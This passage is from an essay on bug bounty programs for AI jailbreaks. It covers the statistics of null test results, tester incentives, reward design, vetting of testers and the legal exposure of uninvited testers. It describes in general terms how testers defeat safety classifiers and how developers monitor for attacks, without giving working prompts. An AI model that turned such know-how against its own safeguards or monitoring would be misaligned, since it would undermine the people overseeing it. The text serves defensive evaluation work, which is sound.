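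Anthropic now runs both a standing program and special contests. In a February 2026 risk report, it described a test on eight biological questions, with more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. It said it generally runs a dedicated bounty before significantly changing its classifiers. The report listed the top reward as $45,000, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated March 16, listed it as $35,000. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced released model, with the same classifiers that are applied to customers.

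### What a null result proves

Assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then

*e*^(−*rT*)

If *r* is high, a long search is unlikely to find nothing. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound on *r* at the rate for which the probability of finding nothing is 5%. Solving *e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *r* = ln 20 / *T*, or almost exactly 3/*T*.

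For 3,000 hours, the bound is one discovery per 1,000 hours. It falls to 0.63 per 1,000 hours for the first contest's central estimate of 4,720 hours, and rises to about three per 1,000 hours for 1,000 hours. Anthropic's bounty on its Fable 5 model, held before the model's release in June 2026, was roughly the size of that last case, with no universal jailbreak found in over 1,000 hours. SecurityWeek covered the company's response to a jailbreak claim made soon after the launch.

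The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test result, and the true rate may be far lower. But even one discovery per 1,000 hours would be a serious weakness in a popular product. At that rate, an attacker who worked for 1,000 hours would have a 63% chance of success. If a thousand users each spent an hour on the model on release day, on average one of them would find a universal jailbreak.

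It is also hard to rank systems with so few jailbreaks. The demo produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours. If the same rate had applied to the prototype, a 3,000-hour contest would have had a 44% chance of producing none. The two results are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards differed in strength.

The latest classifiers raise the same problem. The older system with separate classifiers had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, testers would expect to find 1.1 in the final test's 198,000 queries, and would find none about 32% of the time. The final test therefore can't show by itself that the new system resists universal jailbreaks better than the old one. High-risk vulnerabilities provide more data. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 in the older system and a total of eight in the three newer systems over 993,000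 queries, which is less than half the rate. This is fairly good evidence that the new designs helped, but poor evidence about which of the three is best.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Anthropic's safeguards report estimated that the four winners in the demo each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even those who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A tester is therefore much less likely to find a universal jailbreak in any of the first few hours than in the fiftieth.

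Two contests that each total 3,000 hours of testing can provide very different evidence. Suppose one has 60 testers who work 50 hours each, and the other has 300 who work 10 hours each. If finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 33 hours, each tester in the smaller group has 17 hours left in which to find one, or 1,020 hours across the group. The larger group has none, so its failure to find one provides no evidence about persistent attackers. In Anthropic's first contest, active testers averaged about 26 hours, though some must have worked much longer. Developers should publish how the hours were distributed among testers as well as the total.

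A standing program also can't simply add up its testing hours from month to month. Anthropic says it has changed its classifiers repeatedly, and a thousand hours on one version may reveal little about the next. The company also trains on its testers' attempts, which improves the safeguards but may make them especially strong against the approaches those testers tend to use.

### Are paid testers like attackers?

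The calculation gives the testers' rate of discovery, but the developer wants to know the attackers' rate. Anthropic's testers had clear advantages over attackers. Those in the first contest received a description of the system's architecture, and those in the demo could submit an answer to an automated grader and learn immediately whether it was good enough. An attacker usually has to follow the instructions in a laboratory to find that out. Each demo winner needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question alone. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the system.

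Attackers also have the advantage of choosing their own questions and working for as long as they like, and they have no reason to prefer a single universal jailbreak to several narrow ones. All four winning entrants in the demo eventually got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is 1.1 successes per 1,000 hours, four times the rate for universal jailbreaks alone. Sharma and colleagues partly allowed for the use of several narrow jailbreaks by combining each tester's reports. At the stricter mark, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best tester in the first contest had answers to six of the ten questions.

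The reward affects how much detail testers try to get. In the first contest, they earned it once an answer had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed, though an attacker would want the remaining detail. Some highly skilled people may also stay away because they can earn more elsewhere or don't want to work under the program's rules.

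Paid testers can miss what stronger testers find. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage classifier in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did. Those experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, but an attacker with similar skills could presumably do the same. The null result is therefore best read as evidence about moderately skilled people working mostly by hand.

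Governments can supply some of these stronger testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave testers from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. The company found that sustained work with such teams revealed more complex flaws than single evaluations did. Ordinary attackers would not see those scores, so a jailbreak found this way may overstate the danger from the public. But if even these testers find nothing, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a bounty can offer.

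Many attackers will copy a published jailbreak instead of searching for their own, so they need only one person anywhere in the world to find one and post it. Anthropic considers this kind of copying the most important route to misuse. A contest with a few hundred people is too small to predict what the whole public will discover, so the developer also has to watch for jailbreaks after release.

### Measuring the whole program

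The number of reports is a poor measure of a program because it falls both when safeguards improve and when good testers lose interest. The number of active testers is also a weak measure. Anthropic's figure of more than 100 a month shows that people take part, but not that they can find the problems that matter.

A better measure is the share of known jailbreaks that reached the program before anyone else reported or published them. If a developer learns of 12 universal jailbreaks in a year, six first through the bounty, four from social media and two from government testers, the share is 50%. A low share suggests that finders don't know about the program, can't get in or prefer to publish. Anthropic collects much of the data it would need to calculate this. It accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people have seen in public and pays outside firms to look for them on forums and black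 markets.

The share is only as reliable as the developer's search for jailbreaks elsewhere, since a developer that never looks will score 100%. 0DIN, which runs a separate bounty for AI flaws, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had 11 ways past Fable 5's safeguards before a researcher publicized one. 0DIN has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and the bypasses may not be universal. Still, a developer that counted only its own reports and the news would have missed all 11, unless 0DIN had passed them on.

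Developers can also estimate how many jailbreaks nobody has reported, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a bounty finds 12 jailbreaks, and government testers working separately on the same system find eight, including four that the bounty also found. The testers found a third of the bounty's jailbreaks, so their eight are probably about a third of the total, which would be 24. Together the two groups know of 16, which leaves about eight undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

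The developer could test the participants by secretly weakening a safeguard in a known way and recording how long they take to notice. If they miss the planted flaw, their failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. The software fault in the first contest was in effect an accidental test of this kind, and at least one participant noticed it. A planned test would need a closed system, so that no customer could exploit the weakness.

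Bounty traffic can also show whether the developer would notice a real attack. The safeguards report of May 2025 proposed running monitoring classifiers on testers' accounts, where the company knows which attacks succeeded. If monitoring flagged 15 of 20 successful attacks, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of going unnoticed. By February 2026, Anthropic had lowered the priority of this after-the-fact monitoring because it had not proved "actionable enough". The help page published the following month still listed testing the company's monitoring as one of the program's aims.

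## Setting the payment, and what payment has been shown to buy

Two testers might send a developer the same universal jailbreak a day apart. The developer can pay only the first, pay both in full, or pay the second a smaller amount for showing that the attack is easy to find. It also has to set the full amount and decide whether to pay a tester who only partly succeeds.

### Forms of payment

Software bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This keeps costs down and rewards people for reporting quickly, but it makes a finder's income depend on how fast her rivals work, which she can't see. OpenAI has applied a similar rule to credit, acknowledging the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a change in code or configuration. Under that rule, a finding that the company understands but can't fix earns no acknowledgment.

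If a developer pays for every valid report, including duplicates, finders don't risk losing the payment to someone who reports first. But a finder could share her jailbreak with friends, who would each submit it and collect the fee, so the developer has to check usage logs to confirm that they worked separately. Duplicate reports from people who did are useful, because the overlap between independent searchers helps the developer estimate how many jailbreaks remain unreported.

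Publishing a range of rewards lets a developer adjust each payment for details that a severity label doesn't capture. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) dropped its ranges because they created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. It now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. It can still add bonuses, and it offers higher rewards in a VIP program that recruits from the public one.

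Partial awards matter most when few people can win the full prize. OpenAI (2026) may grant smaller awards for partial wins in its biology bounty, at its discretion. Anthropic's first contest instead tied rewards to the number of questions answered. With a formula, testers can work out in advance how much a partial win would pay, rather than guessing what the company will decide. But they can also exploit the formula, as some of Anthropic's testers did with very long answers.

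The reward can also rise until somebody claims it. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, describe an auction proposed by Ozment, in which the reward starts at *R*₀ and grows by a fixed amount ε per unit of time:

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ + ε*t*

When a bounty rises over time, finders who wait earn more but may lose the whole payment to someone who reports first. A rising bounty suits flaws that get harder to find. Its drawback for dangerous capabilities is that it pays people to delay reporting a working jailbreak.

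Grants pay people before they have found anything. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that by March 2025, OpenAI had funded 28 cybersecurity research projects and was introducing small grants as credits for using its models. A grant pays researchers even if they find nothing, but it can also draw their attention away from regular bounty work. Wang and colleagues report that this happened when Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best researchers in December 2024.

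Credits are worth little to people who have no use for the models. Public recognition can matter more, and Maillart and colleagues note that a rare or critical finding can help make a career. In a survey cited in Bugcrowd's *Guide to Working with Hackers* (2025), 28% of hackers on the bounty platform gave personal development as their primary reason for hacking. Money still matters. According to Wang and colleagues, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, a 2023 survey by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, found that rewards were among the most important motives. Recognition is harder to offer for jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges researchers in a public catalogue only for technical security flaws, and an NDA may prevent a finder from telling a future employer what she did.

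### The finder's calculation

Suppose a specialist values her time at $100 an hour and expects a search to take 100 hours. The search costs her $10,000, so with a single prize of *R* dollars she breaks even if her chance of winning is

*w* = 10,000 / *R*

To break even, she needs a 40% chance of winning $25,000 or a 20% chance of winning $50,000. OpenAI therefore halved the chance she needs when it doubled its biology reward, but 20% is still high for a hard target. In Anthropic's public demo, only four of 339 entrants won anything, and the $55,000 in prizes averaged about $162 per entrant. If she also has a 30% chance of a $5,000 partial award, which adds an expected $1,500, the chance she needs of winning $50,000 falls to 17%.

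Whether a developer pays for duplicate findings can matter as much as the amount it pays. Suppose ten such specialists each search for 100 hours, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the developer pays $50,000 for every valid finding, each specialist expects $10,000, or $100 an hour, and breaks even, while the developer expects to pay $100,000. If it pays only the first finder, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of paying anyone, so its expected cost falls to about $44,600. But each specialist then expects only about $4,460, or $45 an hour.

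Under the first-finder rule, the prize would have to be about $112,000 for the specialists to break even, which would bring the developer's expected cost back to $100,000. A first-finder prize therefore saves money only if testers misjudge their chances or work partly for reasons other than money, as many apparently do. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first contest, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $472,000. Whether developers should rely on so much unpaid work is also an ethical question.

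A specialist whose odds of winning a $50,000 prize are just good enough to break even on average still has an 80% chance of earning nothing. Someone with a steady salary can afford that risk more easily than someone who lives on bounties. Fees and partial awards bring in people who can't afford the risk, though a developer may have to lower the top prize to fund these payments.

### OpenAI's rewards for security and safety

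OpenAI raised its security rewards in early November 2026. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex, can now earn a base award of up to $30,000. The maximum base award for exceptional critical flaws stayed at $100,000. OpenAI had announced the increase to that level from $20,000 in *Security on the path to AGI* in March 2025.

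Bonuses multiply the base award. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains OpenAI's largest example, in which a flaw in a recent feature earns a multiplier of 1.30 and a high-quality report earns 1.15. The finder also belongs to the highest of five loyalty tiers. The article doesn't give that tier's multiplier, but the total implies that it is 1.15:

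$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for finding it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure matches a $30,000 base award with the same three bonuses, so both of OpenAI's hypothetical examples show the best case. The last two rows below apply the multipliers to a finder with no loyalty bonus.

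| Flaw and finder | Base | Recent feature | Quality | Loyalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exceptional flaw, top loyalty tier | $100,000 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 | $171,925 |
| Account takeover, top loyalty tier | $30,000 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 | $51,577 |
| Account takeover, no loyalty bonus | $30,000 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 | $44,850 |
| The same in an older feature | $30,000 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 | $34,500 |

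The quality bonus pays for work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have to do, since a reliable demonstration shows them when an attacker can exploit the flaw and what damage it causes. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify, because it would pay a veteran $22,425 more than a newcomer for an identical report of an exceptional flaw. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. If it does the same with later increases, researchers who expect an increase will have less reason to hold back their reports.

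Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what most finders earn. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that researchers found 14 flaws on the program's first day in April 2023, when the maximum was $20,000. They earned an average of $1,287.50, though most awards were between $200 and $300. By March 2026, the maximum was five times as high, but the recent average was about $591. Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, although the article gives that kind of flaw as an example of an exceptional one, with a base award of up to $100,000.

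The November increase was for security flaws, and safety findings generally earn less. If a server flaw exposes a user's email, OpenAI might rate the flaw as critical and pay up to $30,000 before bonuses. If text on a web page makes an agent forward the same email, the Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, though the user's loss is the same. If OpenAI's staff move such a report from the security program to the safety program, its maximum falls by three quarters. The $50,000 biology reward exceeds the base award for an ordinary critical flaw but is half the maximum for an exceptional one.

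Competition from other buyers may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues write that brokers of software attacks tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, though for a much narrower set of flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that higher rewards make responsible disclosure more attractive but can't remove the value an attacker gets from secrecy and exclusive use. A developer probably can't outbid every buyer, so it has to rely partly on finders who wouldn't sell to an attacker at any price.

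### What a higher price buys

Some of the best evidence on price comes from July 2024, when Google roughly tripled its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues studied 957 bugs from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024, using two other Google programs with unchanged reward tables for comparison. They chose this period partly because AI tools for finding bugs had not yet become popular.

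They calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs found. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

| Type of bug | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
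|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 bugs, the estimate was 7.24, with a wide interval of 2.20 to 32.44 because such bugs were rare. The published proportions imply that their frequency rose from about one every three months to just over three a month.

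It is less certain that the higher rewards caused the increase in the total. Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of ten bugs a month in July 2024, separate from any existing trend, but the 95% interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more. The evidence for Tier 0 is stronger because the estimated jump was statistically significant and the comparison programs had no similar increase, though another change at the same time could still have contributed.

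An elasticity of 0.2 makes extra findings expensive, because the developer also pays more for those it would have received anyway. For a small increase, each extra finding costs

*R* × (1 + 1/η)

where *R* is the current reward and η is the elasticity. At 0.2, that is six times the current reward. At 1.34, it is only 1.7 times. Google's increase was large, so the formula fits it only roughly, but the monthly figures can be compared directly. Multiplying bugs by average rewards shows that spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. Even if the increase caused all 13 extra bugs, each cost about $11,500. Some of that money bought better bugs, of course, so the number of bugs alone understates what Google gained.

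The higher rewards didn't attract more newcomers, but a few of those who came were unusually productive. Veterans also found more Tier 0 bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional researchers depend on the income and respond to the size of the reward, while incidental researchers come across bugs as they use Google's products and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile.

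Sridhar and Ng (2021) had already found in *Hacking for Good* that hackers on HackerOne respond weakly to price, with a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 across programs. They concluded that hackers have strong motives besides money. Their estimate is close to Google's for all bugs, and neither study gives a developer much reason to raise every reward by the same percentage.

OpenAI's totals are consistent with higher rewards bringing in more reports, but they are weak evidence. It had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* put the total at 409. The number of rewarded submissions per month rose from about nine to 17 after OpenAI increased its maximum reward fivefold. But OpenAI also released new products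 that year, and researchers had better tools, which may also have contributed to the increase.

### Bounties and salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Flaws reported for bounties made up 28% of those patched in Chrome and 24% in Firefox. Each program cost about as much as one full-time member of a browser security team, who would be very unlikely to find as many flaws alone.

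Google paid more for more important flaws and offered some large rewards, while Mozilla generally paid a flat $3,000. This may be why Google received more than twice as many valid reports for about the same money. But the companies' browsers also differed in their code and their popularity with researchers, and two programs are too few to show whether variable rewards work better than fixed ones.

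Walshe and Simpson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, found that an average program cost less per year than hiring two additional software engineers. Such comparisons favor bounties partly because companies don't pay finders for unsuccessful searches. The company must also employ people to review reports, including invalid ones. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google's own staff would eventually have found the same high-value bugs. If they would have, the bounty led to earlier discovery, which is still useful if attackers are searching too.

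### How programs age

The first months of a bounty program are usually the most productive. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016 and found that the rate of discoveries declined roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since launch. A program with 100 discoveries in its first month would on average have about 37 in its twelfth. Individual programs varied widely, and Twitter's rate stayed almost constant.

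Part of the explanation is that each researcher runs out of ideas. Average cumulative rewards rose with the number of bugs a person had found in a program, but the chance of reaching each further bug fell faster, so searching across many programs offered better prospects than staying with one. New programs also drew people away. In the simplest regression, each new program launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Discoveries rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, with an exponent of 1.10, meaning that twice as many researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs found. That doesn't prove that the extra researchers caused the extra discoveries, because software with many easy bugs also attracts more people.

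Maillart and colleagues recommended that programs focus on recruiting new people instead of retaining those who had already done well, and direct attention to major software updates. OpenAI's 30% bonus for recent features fits the advice about updates, but its loyalty tiers go against the advice about recruitment. Google's experience offers some support for keeping veterans, who contributed much of the increase in Tier 0 bugs. But they did so after rewards rose for everyone, so it doesn't show that veterans need their own bonus.

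### Pricing a jailbreak

Universal jailbreaks, like Google's Tier 0 bugs, are rare and hard to find, so it makes sense for a developer to concentrate its money on the top reward. But the virologist has a career elsewhere and came across the jailbreak while using the product, so she is more like an incidental researcher than a professional bug hunter. A fair payment for her time and an easy way to report might influence her more than raising the maximum from $25,000 to $50,000. Professional jailbreakers would probably respond more to the higher prize, but they might not know enough biology to judge the answers.

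Safeguards may also age differently from ordinary software, because each new model or classifier gives testers a new target and could bring back those who had run out of ideas. A bonus in the first weeks after a change would take advantage of this. The developer must also decide whether a variant that defeats the repaired classifier counts as a duplicate. Paying for such variants would let the developer see whether the repair had worked, but it would also give the finder a reason to hold some back from the first report.

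AI tools are changing how much work it takes to find and report flaws. If they cut the specialist's search from 100 hours to 50, she needs only a 10% chance of winning $50,000. But her rivals have the same tools, so her chance of being first may also fall. The tools also let people generate plausible reports without doing the work. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge in unreliable reports, many generated with AI. News reports cited in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) say that HackerOne paused bounties that spring and that Google halted its open-source program in the autumn. But they also report a Linux kernel leader's view that AI bug reports had gone from junk to legitimate.

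*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that programs will pay less for suspected flaws and more for reports with proof that engineers can use. OpenAI's quality bonus is a modest step in that direction. Some programs also charge a deposit for submissions, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites one bounty platform's rules on this. A deposit makes junk reports expensive to submit, but it also deters honest people with little money, and the virologist might not pay to tell a company about its own mistake.

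None of these studies measured how the number of jailbreaks reported changes with the size of the payment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards, but they also changed their models and safeguards, so comparisons of results before and after the increases are unreliable. A developer with a steady program could find out more by doubling the reward in randomly chosen months while keeping the safeguard and questions the same. With only a few universal jailbreaks a year to compare, it would also need to count partial successes and hours of testing.

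### Outside funders

A company has little reason to pay for findings it would rather not publicize or can't fix. An outside funder could pay for reports like the invented pathogen conversation, which OpenAI's programs don't cover. It could also offer one reward for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, so the finder wouldn't have to negotiate with each company.

In *AI Safety Bounties* (2023), a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Levermore favored having a third party define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reward people who showed that a model had crossed them. He estimated that a well-resourced trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time. But he doubted that bounties would remain beneficial as models became more capable, because accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge might eventually outweigh the gains.

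Spending half of the $500,000 on testing at $100 an hour would buy 2,500 hours, somewhat fewer than in either of Anthropic's first two contests. If testers found no universal jailbreaks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finding them would be about 1.2 per 1,000 hours, assuming that rate is constant. A trial of this size could turn up serious problems, but it couldn't show that a popular model was safe.

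An outside funder also can't repair the flaw. Without the developer's cooperation, its testers see no more than ordinary customers do. The funder must store dangerous results securely and decide who may read them. Its money may replace the company's. If a charity offered $50,000 for jailbreaks of a commercial chatbot, the developer might cut its own reward and receive the same reports for less. To avoid this, the charity could require the company to match its payments, or pay for findings that company programs exclude.

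The case for outside funding is stronger for open-weight models, because testers need no special access and small developers may have no budget for testing. The funder might not be able to get the problems fixed, but the findings would still help governments and companies decide whether to use the model.

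## Admitting testers and protecting them from legal action

Anyone can attack an open-weight model on their own computer without the developer knowing. But a company that runs a model on its own servers decides who may attack the model. It can open its bounty to everyone or choose the participants, and it can thank, ignore, ban or sue people who test the model uninvited.

### Open or vetted entry

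Open entry brings in more testers, which helps because nobody can tell in advance who will find a rare jailbreak. But a successful tester ends up with both a working jailbreak and dangerous answers, and she will still know them whatever contract she signs. Vetting applicants lowers the chance that such a tester means harm.

The loss from vetting testers depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find. Suppose 800 people apply, two of whom want dangerous information for themselves. The developer's screening rejects half of the honest applicants and, on average, three quarters of the dishonest ones. The program then admits 399 honest testers instead of 798, and an average of 0.5 dishonest ones instead of two. If each honest tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, the chance that at least one finds it falls only from almost 100% to 98%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it falls from 55%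 to 33%. The loss would be smaller if the screening kept the best testers, but a short application form may not identify them.

A dishonest tester could already attack the public version of a model from an ordinary account, so the added danger of admitting him depends on what else he gains. A bounty may give him automated grading and an assurance that the company won't ban him for attacking the model. The developer can limit the damage by choosing questions whose answers are relatively safe to spread, as Anthropic tried to do in its first contest. Vetting matters most when testers get a model with its safeguards switched off, because then even an unskilled tester can get dangerous answers.

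Vetting also tends to favor people the company already knows. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programs. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, perhaps because the companies had too few staff to read the applications. These impressions may not be typical, because they came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such work.

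Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies let universities, nonprofits or government bodies choose the testers. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers who wanted social media data from Meta. Each institution would authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse that the company traced to the institution's access keys. This would weaken the company's control over its critics, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could still partner with only a few friendly institutions. An institution responsible for misuse may also be reluctant to approve work on pathogens.

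### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has vetted participants in every round of its biology bounty. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the first round on July 17, 2025, after the release of ChatGPT agent. The company sought people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Participants had to find one prompt that, from a clean chat, would get answers to all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge.

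OpenAI invited testers from a list of people it trusted and took applications from others for 12 days. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Those it accepted needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign an NDA that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The second round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), kept the ten questions, the rewards and the NDA, but also required the jailbreak to work "without prompting moderation". This presumably means that an attack fails if it triggers the company's system for catching prohibited use. The condition makes the test more realistic in one respect, because a real attacker also wants to avoid notice. However, if the company catches an attack only after the model has answered, the attacker still gets the information.

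OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions, all on biology, and limited it to the desktop version of Codex. It also dropped the second prize of $10,000 that earlier rounds had offered to the first team to answer every question with several jailbreaks. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that testing would run from April 28 to July 27.

On July 9, before that round ended, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of either GPT-5.5 or the newer GPT-5.6. The program accepts applications continuously, and people who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round did not need to reapply. Participants must still have a ChatGPT account and sign an NDA, though the announcement doesn't specify what the NDA covers.

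| Announced | Model | Questions | Main rewards | Testing |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 for one universal jailbreak, $10,000 for several jailbreaks that together answer everything | From July 29 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | The same | From September 16 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | April 28 to July 27 |
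| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | Not stated | $50,000 | Continuing |

The shorter list could make the prize much easier to win. If each step has a 60% chance of success, as in the earlier illustration, cutting ten steps to five raises the chance of complete success from 0.6% to 7.8%. But OpenAI may have kept only the hardest questions. Dropping the second prize was questionable, because a tester who answers every question using four jailbreaks can now get at most a smaller, discretionary award, even though four jailbreaks would serve an attacker as well as one.

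The move to a standing program fixes a problem with deadlines. A tester whom OpenAI admitted to the GPT-5.5 round on June 22, the last day for applications, would have started eight weeks after the first group, with only five weeks left to test. Someone else was also more likely to have claimed the prize by then, because it was for the first universal jailbreak.

None of the four announcements gives the number of testers admitted, the hours they worked or the outcome of an earlier round. OpenAI might have offered the higher reward because nobody had won, because good testers were hard to recruit or because it wanted more of them. Testers can't say which without breaking their NDAs. Outsiders therefore know much more about Anthropic's early contests than about OpenAI's, even though OpenAI has published its entry conditions clearly. OpenAI could report hours and results without revealing any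 prompt.

### What an uninvited tester risks

A single jailbreak can expose an uninvited tester to claims under contract, computer-misuse and copyright law. Companies usually enforce the contract first, because they can close an account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

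Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so it's impossible to tell how common such bans were. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. But even occasional bans can change what people study. Some researchers chose milder attacks, and many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account ban. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the same proposal, also mentioned researchers' concern that they could lose jobs at the companies if they broke the rules.

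The researchers found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies in the 2024 study: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection. Some had safe harbors, but mostly for conventional security work, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the study, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, but the boundaries of that protection remained unclear.

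**Computer misuse.** In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. It's unclear how the law applies to a jailbreak. The virologist pays for her account and never enters anyone else's, but she obtains answers that the company tried to block.

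In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw solely in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to improve safety or security. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the act.

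A dangerous capability fits this definition poorly, because a model that explains pathogen work correctly may have no security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Another part of the policy may help the virologist more. Under that part, violating an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, whatever the visitor's purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects such limits to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision on the scope of the act.

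The policy restrains prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing. According to a legal note on JD Supra, it has no effect on civil liability, and the department's comments emphasize technical barriers, as well as contracts, in deciding when someone has exceeded authorized access. A company could argue that its classifier is such a barrier and that the virologist broke through it. She could reply that the classifier filters what the model writes and does not control who may use the model.

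**Copyright.** Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can also sue over violations. Circumvention is a crime when someone does it willfully and "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain", so bounty hunters have more reason to worry about prosecution than academics do.

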